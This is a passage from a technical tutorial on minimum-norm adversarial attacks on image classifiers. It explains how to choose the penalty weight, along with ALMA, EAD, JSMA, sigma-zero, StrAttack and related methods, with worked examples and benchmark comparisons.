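| 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 (fails) |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.485 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.866 | 0.2 |

The threshold of 0.08 is specific to this pixel. For an image with margin m, whose margin falls steadily at a rate g along the gradient, the same calculation gives δ = cg/2. The attack reaches the boundary, at m/g, when

c = 2m/g²

An image with a margin of 1 and a gradient of 5 needs a c of 0.08, and one with a margin of 10 and a gradient of 2 needs a c of 5. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 multiplies both m and g by 100, so the threshold falls to a hundredth of its value, although the smallest misleading change stays the same. (With the plain size, the threshold is 1/g whatever the margin.)

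The best c varies even more among real images than between these two. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports the best c that Carlini and Wagner's attack found for each of a set of MNIST digits. The values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32). Attacks on adversarially trained models often needed higher values. This fits the formula if adversarial training makes the margin change more slowly, because g is squared.

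### When the penalty gives the right answer

A penalty is called exact if, for some finite c, the combined objective and the original constrained problem share a solution. This is easy to check with the hinge loss. It is zero for every successful change, so successful changes differ in the objective only by their size. If the change that minimises the objective succeeds, no smaller successful change exists. This argument does not require the network to be convex.

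This requires a large enough c to exist, so the loss must have a nonzero slope where it meets the boundary. Squaring the hinge makes that slope zero. For example, minimising δ² + c · max(0, 1 − 5δ)² gives δ = 5c/(1 + 25c), which is 0.192 for c = 1 and 0.19992 for c = 100. Because δ approaches the boundary at 0.2 but never reaches it, the attack fails at every c, and the penalty is called inexact. A softplus loss gives the right answer at only one value of c.

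Without convexity, even that one value may not exist. Suppose a solver has only three options, scored by a loss that keeps rewarding confidence:

| Option | Size term | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 5 | Fails |
| Change that barely succeeds | 3.0 | 0.6 | Succeeds |
| Change that succeeds confidently | 3.2 | 0.05 | Succeeds |

The middle option is the smallest successful change. It beats no change only if c is above 0.68 and the confident change only if c is below 0.36, so no value of c selects it. This could not happen in a convex problem, because scaling the confident change by 0.94 would give a size term of at most 3.0 and a loss of at most 0.36, which is better than the middle option. With a hinge loss, both successful options would have a loss of zero, so the smaller would have the lower total.

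Carlini and Wagner call the constrained and combined problems equivalent, in the sense that some c makes their optimal solutions match. This is true for their preferred logit loss, which is a hinge, as long as the loss has a slope at the boundary, but it need not hold for the other losses they tested. The equivalence also applies only to optimal solutions, whereas gradient descent on a deep network finds only local ones. Szegedy and colleagues caution that the method is exact for convex losses and approximate for neural networks, which better describes what an attack returns.

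### How sensitive the result is to c

Carlini and Wagner measured the effect of c by running their attack with the logit loss on MNIST, using values of c from 0.01 to 100, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always succeeded when c was above 1, but the changes to the images got larger above 1.

A large c did no harm with a hinge in the one-pixel example, but the solver can make it harmful. With plain gradient descent and a step factor of 0.01, c = 100 makes the first step 0.01 × 5 × 100 = 5, which the box constraint cuts to 1. The loss is then zero, and the size term shrinks the change by only 2% per step, so it takes 79 steps to come back to 0.203. The next step crosses the boundary, and the penalty returns the pixel to 1. A single pixel can only come back along the same path, but with thousands of pixels, the first step can put the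 image in a region of wrong answers far from the nearest such region, and shrinking the change won't move it to a better one.

Carlini and Wagner recommend using the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the smallest distance that any c gave, and in 98% it was within 30%. That smallest distance may itself be larger than the true minimum. An error of this kind is tolerable in an average over many images, but for a single image it could easily be larger than the difference between two models.

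### Binary search and what it costs

The search for c relies on a simple fact about exact minimisation. Let S and F be the size term and the loss at the solution, for a smaller weight a and a larger weight b. Each solution is at least as good as the other under its own weight:

S_a + aF_a ≤ S_b + aF_b and S_b + bF_b ≤ S_a + bF_a

Adding the two inequalities gives F_b ≤ F_a, and substituting this into the first gives S_b ≥ S_a. Raising c therefore never increases the loss or shrinks the change. This means an attack can raise c until it succeeds, then repeatedly halve the interval between the highest failing value and the lowest successful one. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee these inequalities, so on a real network the search can discard the half of the interval that contains the better value of c.

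The table shows such a search on the one-pixel example with the softplus. The search starts at c = 0.01, multiplies c by ten until the first success, and then bisects.

| Try | c | δ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.018 | Fails |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.143 | Fails |
| 3 | 1 | 0.485 | Succeeds |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.387 | Succeeds |
| 5 | 0.325 | 0.303 | Succeeds |
| 6 | 0.2125 | 0.240 | Succeeds |
| 7 | 0.156 | 0.197 | Fails |
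| 8 | 0.184 | 0.219 | Succeeds |
| 9 | 0.170 | 0.208 | Succeeds |

Trying nine values of c brings the change to within 4% of the minimum, but in a real attack each try is a complete optimisation run. Carlini and Wagner's comparison of losses took 200,000 steps per instance for each loss, and each step needed a forward and a backward pass. Most of those steps made little difference, since the two found that Adam came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps 92% of the time. Their ℓ0 attack uses a cruder search, which starts with c at about 10⁻⁴, doubles it after every failure and stops when it exceeds about 10¹⁰.

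The attack also has to store the smallest successful change it finds during the minimisation, because the last image it produces may not be the closest to the original. The implementation in the widely used attack library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) does this, and it stops the search if c passes an upper limit.

### Too few steps, or the wrong default

In 2018, Rony and colleagues tested the effect of cutting the search short. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each, then with four values and 25 steps each, and then with one fixed value and 100 steps. They tuned the learning rate and starting c of the short versions separately for each set of images, which favours those versions. The figures for the hardest target on ImageNet cover 100 randomly chosen classes, and the full search's result there is the one Carlini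 and Wagner reported.

| Test images | Values of c × steps | Untargeted success | Mean ℓ2 | Hardest-target success | Mean ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 1.40 | 100% | 2.54 |
| MNIST | 4 × 25 | 100% | 1.74 | 69.9% | 5.01 |
| MNIST | 1 × 100 | 99.4% | 1.59 | 31.7% | 2.61 |
| ImageNet | 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 0.47 | 100% | 2.22 |
| ImageNet | 4 × 25 | 100% | 1.58 | 80.6% | 8.73 |
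| ImageNet | 1 × 100 | 100% | 0.99 | 66.2% | 2.30 |

On ImageNet, the short versions never failed in the untargeted test, but their distances were two to three times as large as the full search's. On MNIST, the mean distance for the hardest targets was 2.61 with one fixed c and 2.54 with the full search, but the 2.61 excludes the 68% of attacks that failed.

The full search takes a lot of computation, though. Even with early stopping, it needed an average of 54,007 gradient computations per MNIST digit, and it ran for over 35 hours on a graphics card for 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

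The attack library torchattacks omits the binary search because, according to its documentation, it takes too much time. It runs Carlini and Wagner's attack with c fixed at 1 and only 50 steps. The documentation also warns that the default c rarely produces adversarial images and suggests a higher value "like 1". Since 1 is now the default, the warning was probably written when the default was lower. Some of the MNIST digits in the 2018 histogram needed a c as high as 32.

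Three details of this code can distort a measurement further:

- When the attack fails, it returns the original image. The distance is then zero, and an evaluator who averages distances without checking the labels will record the failure as a perfect attack.
- Every five steps, the code stops the whole batch if the total cost has risen, so the result for one image can depend on which others share its batch.
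- The code uses the tanh substitution without Carlini and Wagner's slight enlargement, so pure black and white values never move. On MNIST, this rules out most of the background.

Cinà and colleagues found that some implementations compute the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes per step instead of one. These implementations can therefore take fewer steps under a fixed limit on queries.

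### Buying a more secure mistake

Carlini and Wagner's loss has a second setting, the confidence κ:

f(x′) = max(highest other logit − Z_t(x′), −κ)

With κ = 0, the reward stops increasing once the target's logit equals the highest other logit, while with κ = 5 it increases until the target's logit is 5 above every other. In the one-pixel example, the margin has to fall from 1 to −κ, so the change needed grows from 0.2 to (1 + κ)/5, which is 0.4 for κ = 1 and 0.8 for κ = 3. The threshold for c also rises, from 2m/g² to 2(m + κ)/g². It was 0.08 and becomes 0.16 for κ = 1 and 0.32 for κ = 3.

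The extra size lets an example keep working when conditions change, for instance on a different model. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of the resulting images that also misled the other network rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network used defensive distillation, κ had to reach 40. They recommend separately testing any defence with images transferred in this way, because these work even if the defence blocks the gradients that a direct attack needs.

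Measuring the smallest change requires κ = 0, the setting Carlini and Wagner used for their published distances. A nonzero κ means little unless the scale of the logits is also known. If a network's logits are multiplied by 100, a κ of 20 sets the same requirement as a κ of 0.2 did before.

### Adjusting the weight during the attack

Instead of restarting for every c, an attack can correct the weight as it goes along. Optimisation theory has long done this with augmented Lagrangian methods, and in 2020 Rony and colleagues adapted them in an attack called ALMA. It replaces c · f with a penalty function P that has two adjustable numbers, a multiplier μ and a penalty parameter ρ. For a constraint value y, which is positive while the classifier is right:

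- P = μy + μρy² + ρ²y³/6 if y ≥ 0
- P = μy/(1 − ρy) if y < 0

At the boundary, where y = 0, the slope of P is μ, so μ has the same role as c. The slope is greater than μ where the attack fails and smaller where it succeeds. The method sets the next μ to the current slope, which raises the weight after a failure and lowers it after a success.

The one-pixel example shows this working. Set ρ to 1, minimise δ² + P(1 − 5δ) exactly, update μ and repeat:

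| Round | μ, starting high | δ | μ, starting low | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.464 | 0.01 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.186 | 0.265 | 0.057 | 0.181 |
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.220 | 0.072 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.088 | 0.206 | 0.077 | 0.198 |

Both columns of μ approach 0.08, the threshold for the hinge, and nobody has to know that value in advance. The run that started low is still just short of the boundary after four rounds, so a real attack would have to go a little further to succeed.

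Solving every round to the end would be too slow for a network. ALMA therefore updates the weight after every gradient step, and takes the scale-free ratio DLR⁺ as its constraint value. One step runs as follows:

1. Compute DLR⁺ for the current image, and the slope of P at that value.
2. Move μ part of the way towards the slope: the new μ is αμ + (1 − α) × slope, kept between 10⁻⁶ and 10¹².
3. Take a gradient step that lowers the distance plus P, and clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.
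4. After every tenth step, multiply ρ by 1.2 if the attack has not yet succeeded and DLR⁺ has not fallen by at least 5% since the last check.

Both μ and ρ start at 1. If DLR⁺ is 0.5, the slope is 2.125, and with α = 0.9 the multiplier μ rises to 1.11. If DLR⁺ is −0.5, the slope is 0.44 and μ falls to 0.94. At the end, the attack returns the successful image closest to the original.

Without the averaging in step 2, μ spiked whenever the image returned to the correct class, and the penalty then made the perturbation larger. On one MNIST digit, the final ℓ2 distance was 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 with it. Rony and colleagues also tried the most common penalty function of this type, which has a gentler slope. Its multiplier rose too slowly, which triggered more increases in ρ. A high ρ makes success more likely but the final change larger.

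ALMA still needs some tuning. The evaluator must choose how far the first step should move the image, and Rony and colleagues suggest about a tenth of the expected distance. They used 0.1 for ℓ2 and 0.5 for ℓ1 on every model. The step size stays constant until the first success, then shrinks to a hundredth of that value by the end. They set α to 0.5 for runs of 100 steps and 0.9 for runs of 1,000.

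### ALMA against penalty attacks

Rony and colleagues compared ALMA with Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack on four MNIST networks. These are the median distances, with success rates where an attack fell clearly short of 100%:

| Network | Carlini and Wagner, 9 × 1,000 steps | Carlini and Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | ALMA, 100 steps | ALMA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.32 |
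| Trained against ℓ2 changes | 2.76 | 2.69 | 2.68 | 2.59 |
| Trained against ℓ∞ changes | 3.32 | 2.28 | 1.74 | 1.55 |
| Trained for provable ℓ∞ robustness | None (2.6% success) | None (2.6% success) | 4.96 (98.9% success) | 1.26 |

On the first two networks, the gain is mostly in speed, since ALMA with 1,000 steps matched or slightly beat a search that took 90,000. The differences on the last two networks are more serious. An evaluator using only the penalty attack would have judged the fourth network nearly unbreakable, even with ten times as many steps. The paper's 40% success rate for this attack is a geometric mean over the four networks, of which three had rates close to 100% and one had a rate near zero. On the fourth network, DDN, which needs no weight, found smaller changes than ALMA, with a median size of 0.97, though it failed on 0.7% of the digits.

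For photographs, the figures are geometric means of the medians for three networks:

| Attack | Forward passes, CIFAR-10 | Distance, CIFAR-10 | Forward passes, ImageNet | Distance, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 9 × 1,000 steps | 7,976 | 0.40 | 7,248 | 0.57 |
| Carlini and Wagner, 9 × 10,000 steps | 78,081 | 0.40 | 67,479 | 0.57 |
| ALMA, 100 steps | 100 | 0.40 | 100 | 0.38 |
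| ALMA, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 0.38 | 1,000 | 0.35 |

ALMA's advantage is less consistent under ℓ1. With 1,000 steps, it found smaller perturbations than EAD, a penalty attack built for sparse changes, but the gap was much narrower on ImageNet (12.10 against 12.83) than on CIFAR-10 (3.69 against 5.44). With 100 steps, ALMA's perturbations on ImageNet were larger than those from EAD's short version (19.79 against 13.87).

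Rony and colleagues compared ALMA with Carlini and Wagner's penalty attack, using the same perceptual distance in both. For CIEDE2000 colour difference, ALMA found smaller changes on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For LPIPS, the penalty attack found smaller changes on CIFAR-10, at 0.0047 against 0.0060, but used more than six times as many passes. Rony and colleagues write that it was also on par or better on ImageNet, but their printed results there are 0.0207 for the penalty attack and 0.0113 for ALMA. Zhao and colleagues' PerC-AL did much worse than either on CIEDE2000. Rony and colleagues traced this to errors in its code for the colour formula, which produced wrong values and gradients. Zhao and colleagues' own colour-difference figures may therefore be unreliable.

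ALMA did well in later comparisons but did not dominate them. Cinà and colleagues gave every attack 2,000 passes and scored how close its changes came to the smallest found by any of the attacks. Under ℓ1, ALMA scored 97% on a standard CIFAR-10 network, level with the best, but only 55% on one trained for provable robustness, where EAD scored 61%. Under ℓ2, neither ALMA nor Carlini and Wagner's attack made the top five. The limit put Carlini and Wagner's attack at a disadvantage, because its search usually takes far more than 2,000 passes and had to be shortened.

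In 2026, Scionis and colleagues excluded attacks that search for a fixed c from their pool of minimum-norm solvers. Their selection procedure, which adds whichever attack improves the combined result most per query, included ALMA in the ℓ2 set at all three query budgets but never in the ℓ1 set. An attack can be selected without having the best average if it finds smaller changes on the images where the others do badly.

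## Penalties that make the change sparse or smooth

The weight c sets how much the size of a change counts relative to misclassification. The formula for size determines whether an attack spreads its change thinly over the image, concentrates it in a few values, keeps it in patches or makes it smooth.

### One pixel value under three penalties

Many solvers alternate between two moves. A gradient step on the misclassification loss proposes a change a for each pixel value. A proximal step then replaces a with the δ that minimises

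½(δ − a)² + penalty(δ)

The first term keeps δ close to the proposal, and the second charges for size. Three common penalties with weight λ have simple answers:

- A squared penalty, λδ², gives δ = a/(1 + 2λ), so every change shrinks by the same factor.
- An absolute-value penalty, λ|δ|, moves a towards zero by λ and stops at zero. This is soft thresholding.
- A fixed charge of λ for any nonzero change keeps a as it is when |a| is above √(2λ), and sets it to zero otherwise. This is hard thresholding.

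| Proposed change | Squared, λ = 0.5 | Absolute value, λ = 0.05 | Fixed charge, λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The squared penalty has a slope of 2λδ, which shrinks with the change, so reducing a small change to zero barely lowers the penalty. The absolute-value penalty has a slope of λ however small the change is, so a change remains only if it lowers the misclassification loss by more than λ per unit.

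### The elastic-net attack

EAD, the elastic-net attack, mixes the first two penalties. Chen, Sharma and colleagues, in *EAD*, minimise

c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

subject to the box constraint, where f is Carlini and Wagner's logit loss. With β = 0 this is Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the two smooth terms, moves every change towards zero by β, sets changes of β or less to exactly zero and clips the result to the pixel range. A momentum term speeds up the search. EAD tries nine values of c, with 1,000 steps each, and returns either the successful image with the smallest combined size, β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², or the one with the smallest ℓ1 size.

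These are the mean sizes on MNIST for random targets, using the combined rule:

| β | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.63 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| 0.0001 | 20.98 | 1.95 | 0.52 |
| 0.001 | 17.40 | 2.00 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 13.56 | 2.40 | 0.85 |

A β of 0.001 cuts the ℓ1 size by 23% and adds only 2% to the ℓ2 size. Raising β to 0.01 cuts the ℓ1 size by 40% but adds 23% to the ℓ2 size.

Chen and colleagues also minimised the same objective using Adam and the tanh substitution, but raising β from 0 to 0.01 only reduced the ℓ1 size from 22.46 to 22.27. They attribute this to the poor fit between tanh and a penalty with a kink at zero. Part of the difference from EAD may also come from EAD's published shrinkage step, which uses β as its threshold instead of the standard β times the step size. Because EAD's step size starts at 0.01 and then falls, it behaves as if the ℓ1 weight were at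 least 100 times β.

With β = 0.001, EAD and Carlini and Wagner's attack both succeeded on every image, with these mean sizes:

| Attack | MNIST ℓ1 | MNIST ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 ℓ1 | CIFAR-10 ℓ2 | ImageNet ℓ1 | ImageNet ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 22.46 | 1.97 | 13.62 | 0.39 | 232.2 | 0.71 |
| EAD, combined rule | 17.40 | 2.00 | 8.18 | 0.50 | 69.5 | 1.56 |
| EAD, ℓ1 rule | 14.11 | 2.21 | 6.07 | 0.61 | 40.9 | 1.60 |

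The trade-off is largest on ImageNet, where the ℓ1 rule reduces the ℓ1 size by 82% but more than doubles the ℓ2 size and raises the largest change from about 8 levels to 75.

EAD's images also transferred better from an ordinary MNIST network to one trained with defensive distillation. Nearly 99% of them misled the distilled network at a confidence setting κ of 50, while Carlini and Wagner's attack peaked at nearly 88%, at κ = 40. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to EAD's shrinkage step. But the experiment did not hold the size of the change fixed, and EAD's changes are larger in ℓ2 at κ = 0, so some of the advantage may come from larger changes.

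An ℓ1 penalty or budget encourages sparsity but doesn't guarantee it, as the capped attacks showed earlier. The solver also affects how sparse the change is. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares APGD-ℓ1 with an attack called AFW, run under a norm with p = 1.01. AFW changed fewer values on most models, although APGD-ℓ1 was sparser by a less strict measure.

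### Choosing pixels one at a time

Gradient-based solvers can't minimise the number of changed pixels, the ℓ0 count, by penalising it directly. The count stays constant as a nonzero change grows or shrinks, and jumps when the change reaches zero, so its gradient is either zero or undefined.

The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published in 2016, greedily selects pixels to change, two at a time. For every pair of pixels, it uses the gradients of the logits to calculate α, which measures how raising both pixels affects the target class's logit, and β, which measures the summed effect on all the other logits. Among pairs with positive α and negative β, it picks the one with the largest product −αβ, changes both pixels and repeats. For example, it picks a pair with α = 2 and β = −2, which scores 4, over a pair with α = 3 and β = −1, which scores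 3.

Carlini and Wagner point out a flaw in this score. If a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 but the least likely class's logit by 15, JSMA won't choose that pixel, even though the least likely class has no chance of being predicted. The search over pairs also takes about 2³⁶ (nearly 70 billion) operations per step on a 299 × 299 colour image, so Carlini and Wagner recorded JSMA as failing on ImageNet.

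Their own ℓ0 attack works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel available and removing the unimportant ones:

1. Run the ℓ2 attack on the pixels still available, starting from the previous solution.
2. For each pixel, multiply the size of its change by the size of the loss's gradient there. This estimates how much the pixel contributes.
3. Restore the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it.
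4. Repeat until the ℓ2 attack fails, then return the last success.

Ignoring the gradient and removing the pixel with the smallest change is simpler but gave ℓ0 counts 1.5 times as high. The table shows mean ℓ0 counts. For JSMA, it uses the better of two versions for each set of images.

| Attack | Test images | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | MNIST | 17 | 45 | 100 |
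| Carlini and Wagner | MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| JSMA | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| Carlini and Wagner | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) reports that gradients often estimate what a changed pixel already contributes far more reliably than what a new pixel would add, which may explain why removal works better. Its attack therefore follows the gradient ranking more strictly when dropping pixels than when adding them. Elimination ends when the next removal makes the attack fail, but a different and smaller set of pixels may still exist.

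### Thresholds instead of choices

Hard thresholding can handle many pixels at once. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) combines it with a misclassification weight that, like ALMA's, adapts during the attack. Each step lowers a smooth misclassification loss and then applies the proximal step for the chosen norm, which is soft thresholding for ℓ1 and hard thresholding for ℓ0. For colour images, the ℓ0 version resets a whole pixel unless the largest change among its three channels exceeds the threshold.

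With up to 100 random restarts, PDPGD found smaller mean ℓ1 changes than EAD on eight of nine models. The exception was an adversarially trained model on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones, where PDPGD averaged 47.9 and EAD averaged 40.4. On a standard CIFAR-10 model, PDPGD's mean ℓ0 count was 2.9, compared with 4.0 for the next-best attack and 21.3 for JSMA.

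But hard thresholding can trap a search. If the threshold is 0.1 and each gradient step moves a value by 0.05, a value that starts at its original level is reset after every step. Matyasko and Chau start from random noise, which may help. They also tried penalties between the count and ℓ1, such as |δ|^(2/3). The number of changed values can depend heavily on the solver. In a small test on 100 MNIST digits in *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems* (2025), plain hard thresholding changed about 17 values on average, while a penalty method changed about 11 with one inner solver and about 29 with another.

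### A smooth version of the count

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a function that has a usable gradient:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99, a change of 0.03 as 0.47 and a change of 0.003 as 0.009. The attack divides this sum by the number of values and adds the margin, cut off at zero, plus 1 while the classifier is still right. Because this objective has a fixed balance between its parts, σ-zero does not search for c. Each step runs as follows:

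1. Compute the gradient and scale it so that its largest entry is 1 or −1.
2. Take a step and clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
4. Raise τ slightly if the classifier is wrong, and lower it slightly if the classifier is right.

The attack reduces the step size over time and returns the successful change with the lowest count.

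Step 3 is essential because, for very small changes, the smooth count is close to δ²/σ, an ordinary squared penalty, which leaves faint changes everywhere. On one CIFAR-10 model, σ-zero without any threshold changed a median of 3,070 of the 3,072 values. Fixed and adaptive thresholds both reduced this to 32. Without the gradient scaling in step 1, the median was 505 with a fixed threshold and 65 with an adaptive one.

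The main comparison gave each attack 1,000 steps and counted every colour value separately. These are the median counts:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 | ImageNet, standard ResNet-18 | Seconds per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 11 | 32 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack, started from a misclassified image | 16 | 34 | 7 | 232 |
| Fast minimum-norm attack | 26 | 52 | 12 | 0.7 |
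| PDPGD | 63 | 75 | Not run | Not run |
| EAD | 90 | 800 | 460 | 4.1 |

The medians include a zero for each image that the model already gets wrong. ResNet-18 misclassifies nearly a quarter of unaltered ImageNet photographs, so its median of 5 understates the change needed to fool it on the images it gets right. Cinà and colleagues got PDPGD's poor results with default settings, whereas its designers tuned it and used many restarts.

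σ-zero also did well against attacks designed for a fixed count. Across the main MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests, it had the highest success rate, alone or tied, in 22 of 26 comparisons. Three of the four exceptions involved a single CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ1 changes, on which a version of Zhong and Liu's Sparse-PGD did slightly better.

By 2026, σ-zero was the main component of the ℓ0 attack ensembles that Scionis and colleagues built. Their selection procedure gave it 3,200 of 4,000 queries in the smallest ensemble and 8,500 of 12,000 in the largest, counting restarts and targeted runs. PDPGD received 600 and 3,200, and the fast minimum-norm attack received 200 and 300. PDPGD used the |δ|^(2/3) penalty instead of hard thresholding to make its changes sparser. On models not used to design it, the largest ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8% of the best result from the whole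 pool. The pool contains only these three ℓ0 solvers, so an ensemble can score highly even if all three miss a smaller change. The field has not settled on one test. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* names a different ensemble, sparse-AutoAttack, as the current standard when changes are measured by the number of pixels altered. Sparse-AutoAttack combines two versions of Sparse-PGD with a random search that needs no gradients.

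### Keeping the change in patches

A sparse attack may scatter its changed pixels across the image. To keep them together, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, divide the image into square groups and add up the ℓ2 length of the change in each:

‖δ in group 1‖₂ + ‖δ in group 2‖₂ + …

Because the lengths are not squared, this penalty applies soft thresholding to whole groups. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. A group with proposed changes of (0.3, 0.4) has a length of 0.5, which shrinks to 0.4, so the changes become (0.24, 0.32). A group with proposed changes of (0.03, 0.04) has a length of 0.05, which is below the threshold, so both changes become zero.

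StrAttack combines the group penalty with the logit loss, the squared ℓ2 size and a cap on the largest change. No single step handles all four well, so StrAttack keeps several copies of the perturbation. It scales one down for the squared ℓ2 penalty, applies the group threshold to a second and clips a third to the permitted range. It updates a fourth with a gradient step on the loss, and uses multipliers to push the copies towards the same values. Once it has found its groups, it can freeze them and optimise again without the group penalty.

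With random targets, StrAttack and Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack both always succeeded:

| Test images | Attack | Values changed | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | 2,956 | 12.1 | 0.35 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10 | StrAttack | 487 | 7.1 | 0.35 | 0.050 |
| ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner | 263,140 | 198 | 0.68 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet | StrAttack | 52,328 | 152 | 1.06 | 0.075 |

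Xu and colleagues say that the patches do not increase the perturbation's ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size. This is nearly true on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the ℓ2 size grew by 56% and the largest change was two and a half times as large. They also tried to make Carlini and Wagner's perturbations equally sparse by deleting the smallest changes afterwards. Only 6.7% of the resulting images still misled the classifier, so an attack needs to apply the penalty during the search.

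Groups that tile the image force every patch onto a fixed grid. Overlapping groups allow patches in more positions, but each value then belongs to several groups, and StrAttack needs an extra copy of the perturbation for every group. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that its own method needs computation proportional to n²/s², for windows n pixels wide placed s pixels apart. Windows of width 4 placed one pixel apart therefore need about 16 times as much computation as windows placed side by side. Zhong and Liu count groups directly, using the smallest number that covers all the changed pixels. Their attack searches over the settings of on-off switches, one for each group.

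### Charging for roughness

A total-variation penalty charges for differences between neighbouring changes:

TV(δ) = Σ |δ at a pixel − δ at the next pixel|

The sum runs over horizontal and vertical neighbours. Three changes to a row of six pixels have the same ℓ1 size but very different total variation:

| Changes | ℓ1 | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
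| 0, 0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The absolute-value version of total variation gives the same penalty to one jump of 0.6 as to six steps of 0.1, so it permits flat patches with sharp edges. Squaring the differences gives a penalty of 0.36 for the jump and 0.06 for the steps, which favours gradual slopes. Neither version penalises brightening the whole image evenly, so the objective still needs a size term or a cap. In the EAD paper, "total variation" instead means the ℓ1 size of the perturbation.

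Requiring a smooth change can make it much larger. If a linear classifier gives two neighbouring pixels weights of 4 and −3, and the margin is 1, the smallest ℓ2 change has length 0.2 and moves the pixels in opposite directions. A flat change must move both pixels by 1, which gives a length of 1.41. A total-variation penalty is therefore poorly suited to measuring the smallest ℓp change, but it suits attacks that have to survive printing and photography. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues used this penalty to design printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition, because cameras capture abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels poorly.

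### Charging only above a tolerance

A hinge penalty is zero up to a tolerance τ and then grows with the excess. Carlini and Wagner needed one for their ℓ∞ attack. Penalising ‖δ‖∞ directly affects only the largest change. If one value has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the penalty pushes down the first and ignores the second, which may grow past it in the same step. The roles then swap, and the search can oscillate without progress. They replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above the tolerance:

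Σ max(0, |δᵢ| − τ)

The tolerance τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current solution; otherwise it stops. For random MNIST targets, the largest change averaged 0.16, which takes about 17 reductions to reach. The iterated fast gradient sign method averaged 0.19 on the same task. On CIFAR-10 the gap was small, with 0.013 for this attack and 0.014 for the iterated method. Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual attack uses a hinge in the same way, but applies it to LPIPS distance instead of the size of pixel changes.

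### Training a network to make the changes

All of these attacks start afresh for each image. A generator is a network that learns to produce perturbations, so that a new image needs only one forward pass. Training adjusts the generator's weights to minimise the same kind of objective, averaged over many images:

average over x of [size of G(x) + c · f(x + G(x))]

Baluja and Fischer's Adversarial Transformation Networks (2017) penalise the difference between the original and altered images. Their misclassification term favours images for which the classifier ranks the target class first and otherwise keeps its original ranking. AdvGAN (Xiao and colleagues, 2018) penalises the ℓ2 size of the change only above a threshold ε, using the hinge max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − ε), where G(x) is the perturbation that the generator produces for image x. It also trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell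 altered images from real ones, and the generator's objective rewards changes that the discriminator fails to detect.

A generator is fast but measures the smallest misleading change imprecisely. It is trained with one weight c for all images, although the best c differs greatly from image to image. It also uses the same network weights for every image and cannot correct a poor result on a particular one. A hinge penalty, which ignores changes up to a set tolerance, makes the measurement even less precise. If two images need changes of length 0.3 and 0.9 and the tolerance is 1, the generator can make a change of length 1 to both without penalty. An evaluator would then record a distance of 1 for each image. These distances are valid upper bounds, but they hide the fact that the first image needs a change only a third as large as the second. Running a minimum-norm attack from the generator's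 output can tighten the bounds, but this requires a separate search for each image.

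## Moving along the boundary or tightening a size limit

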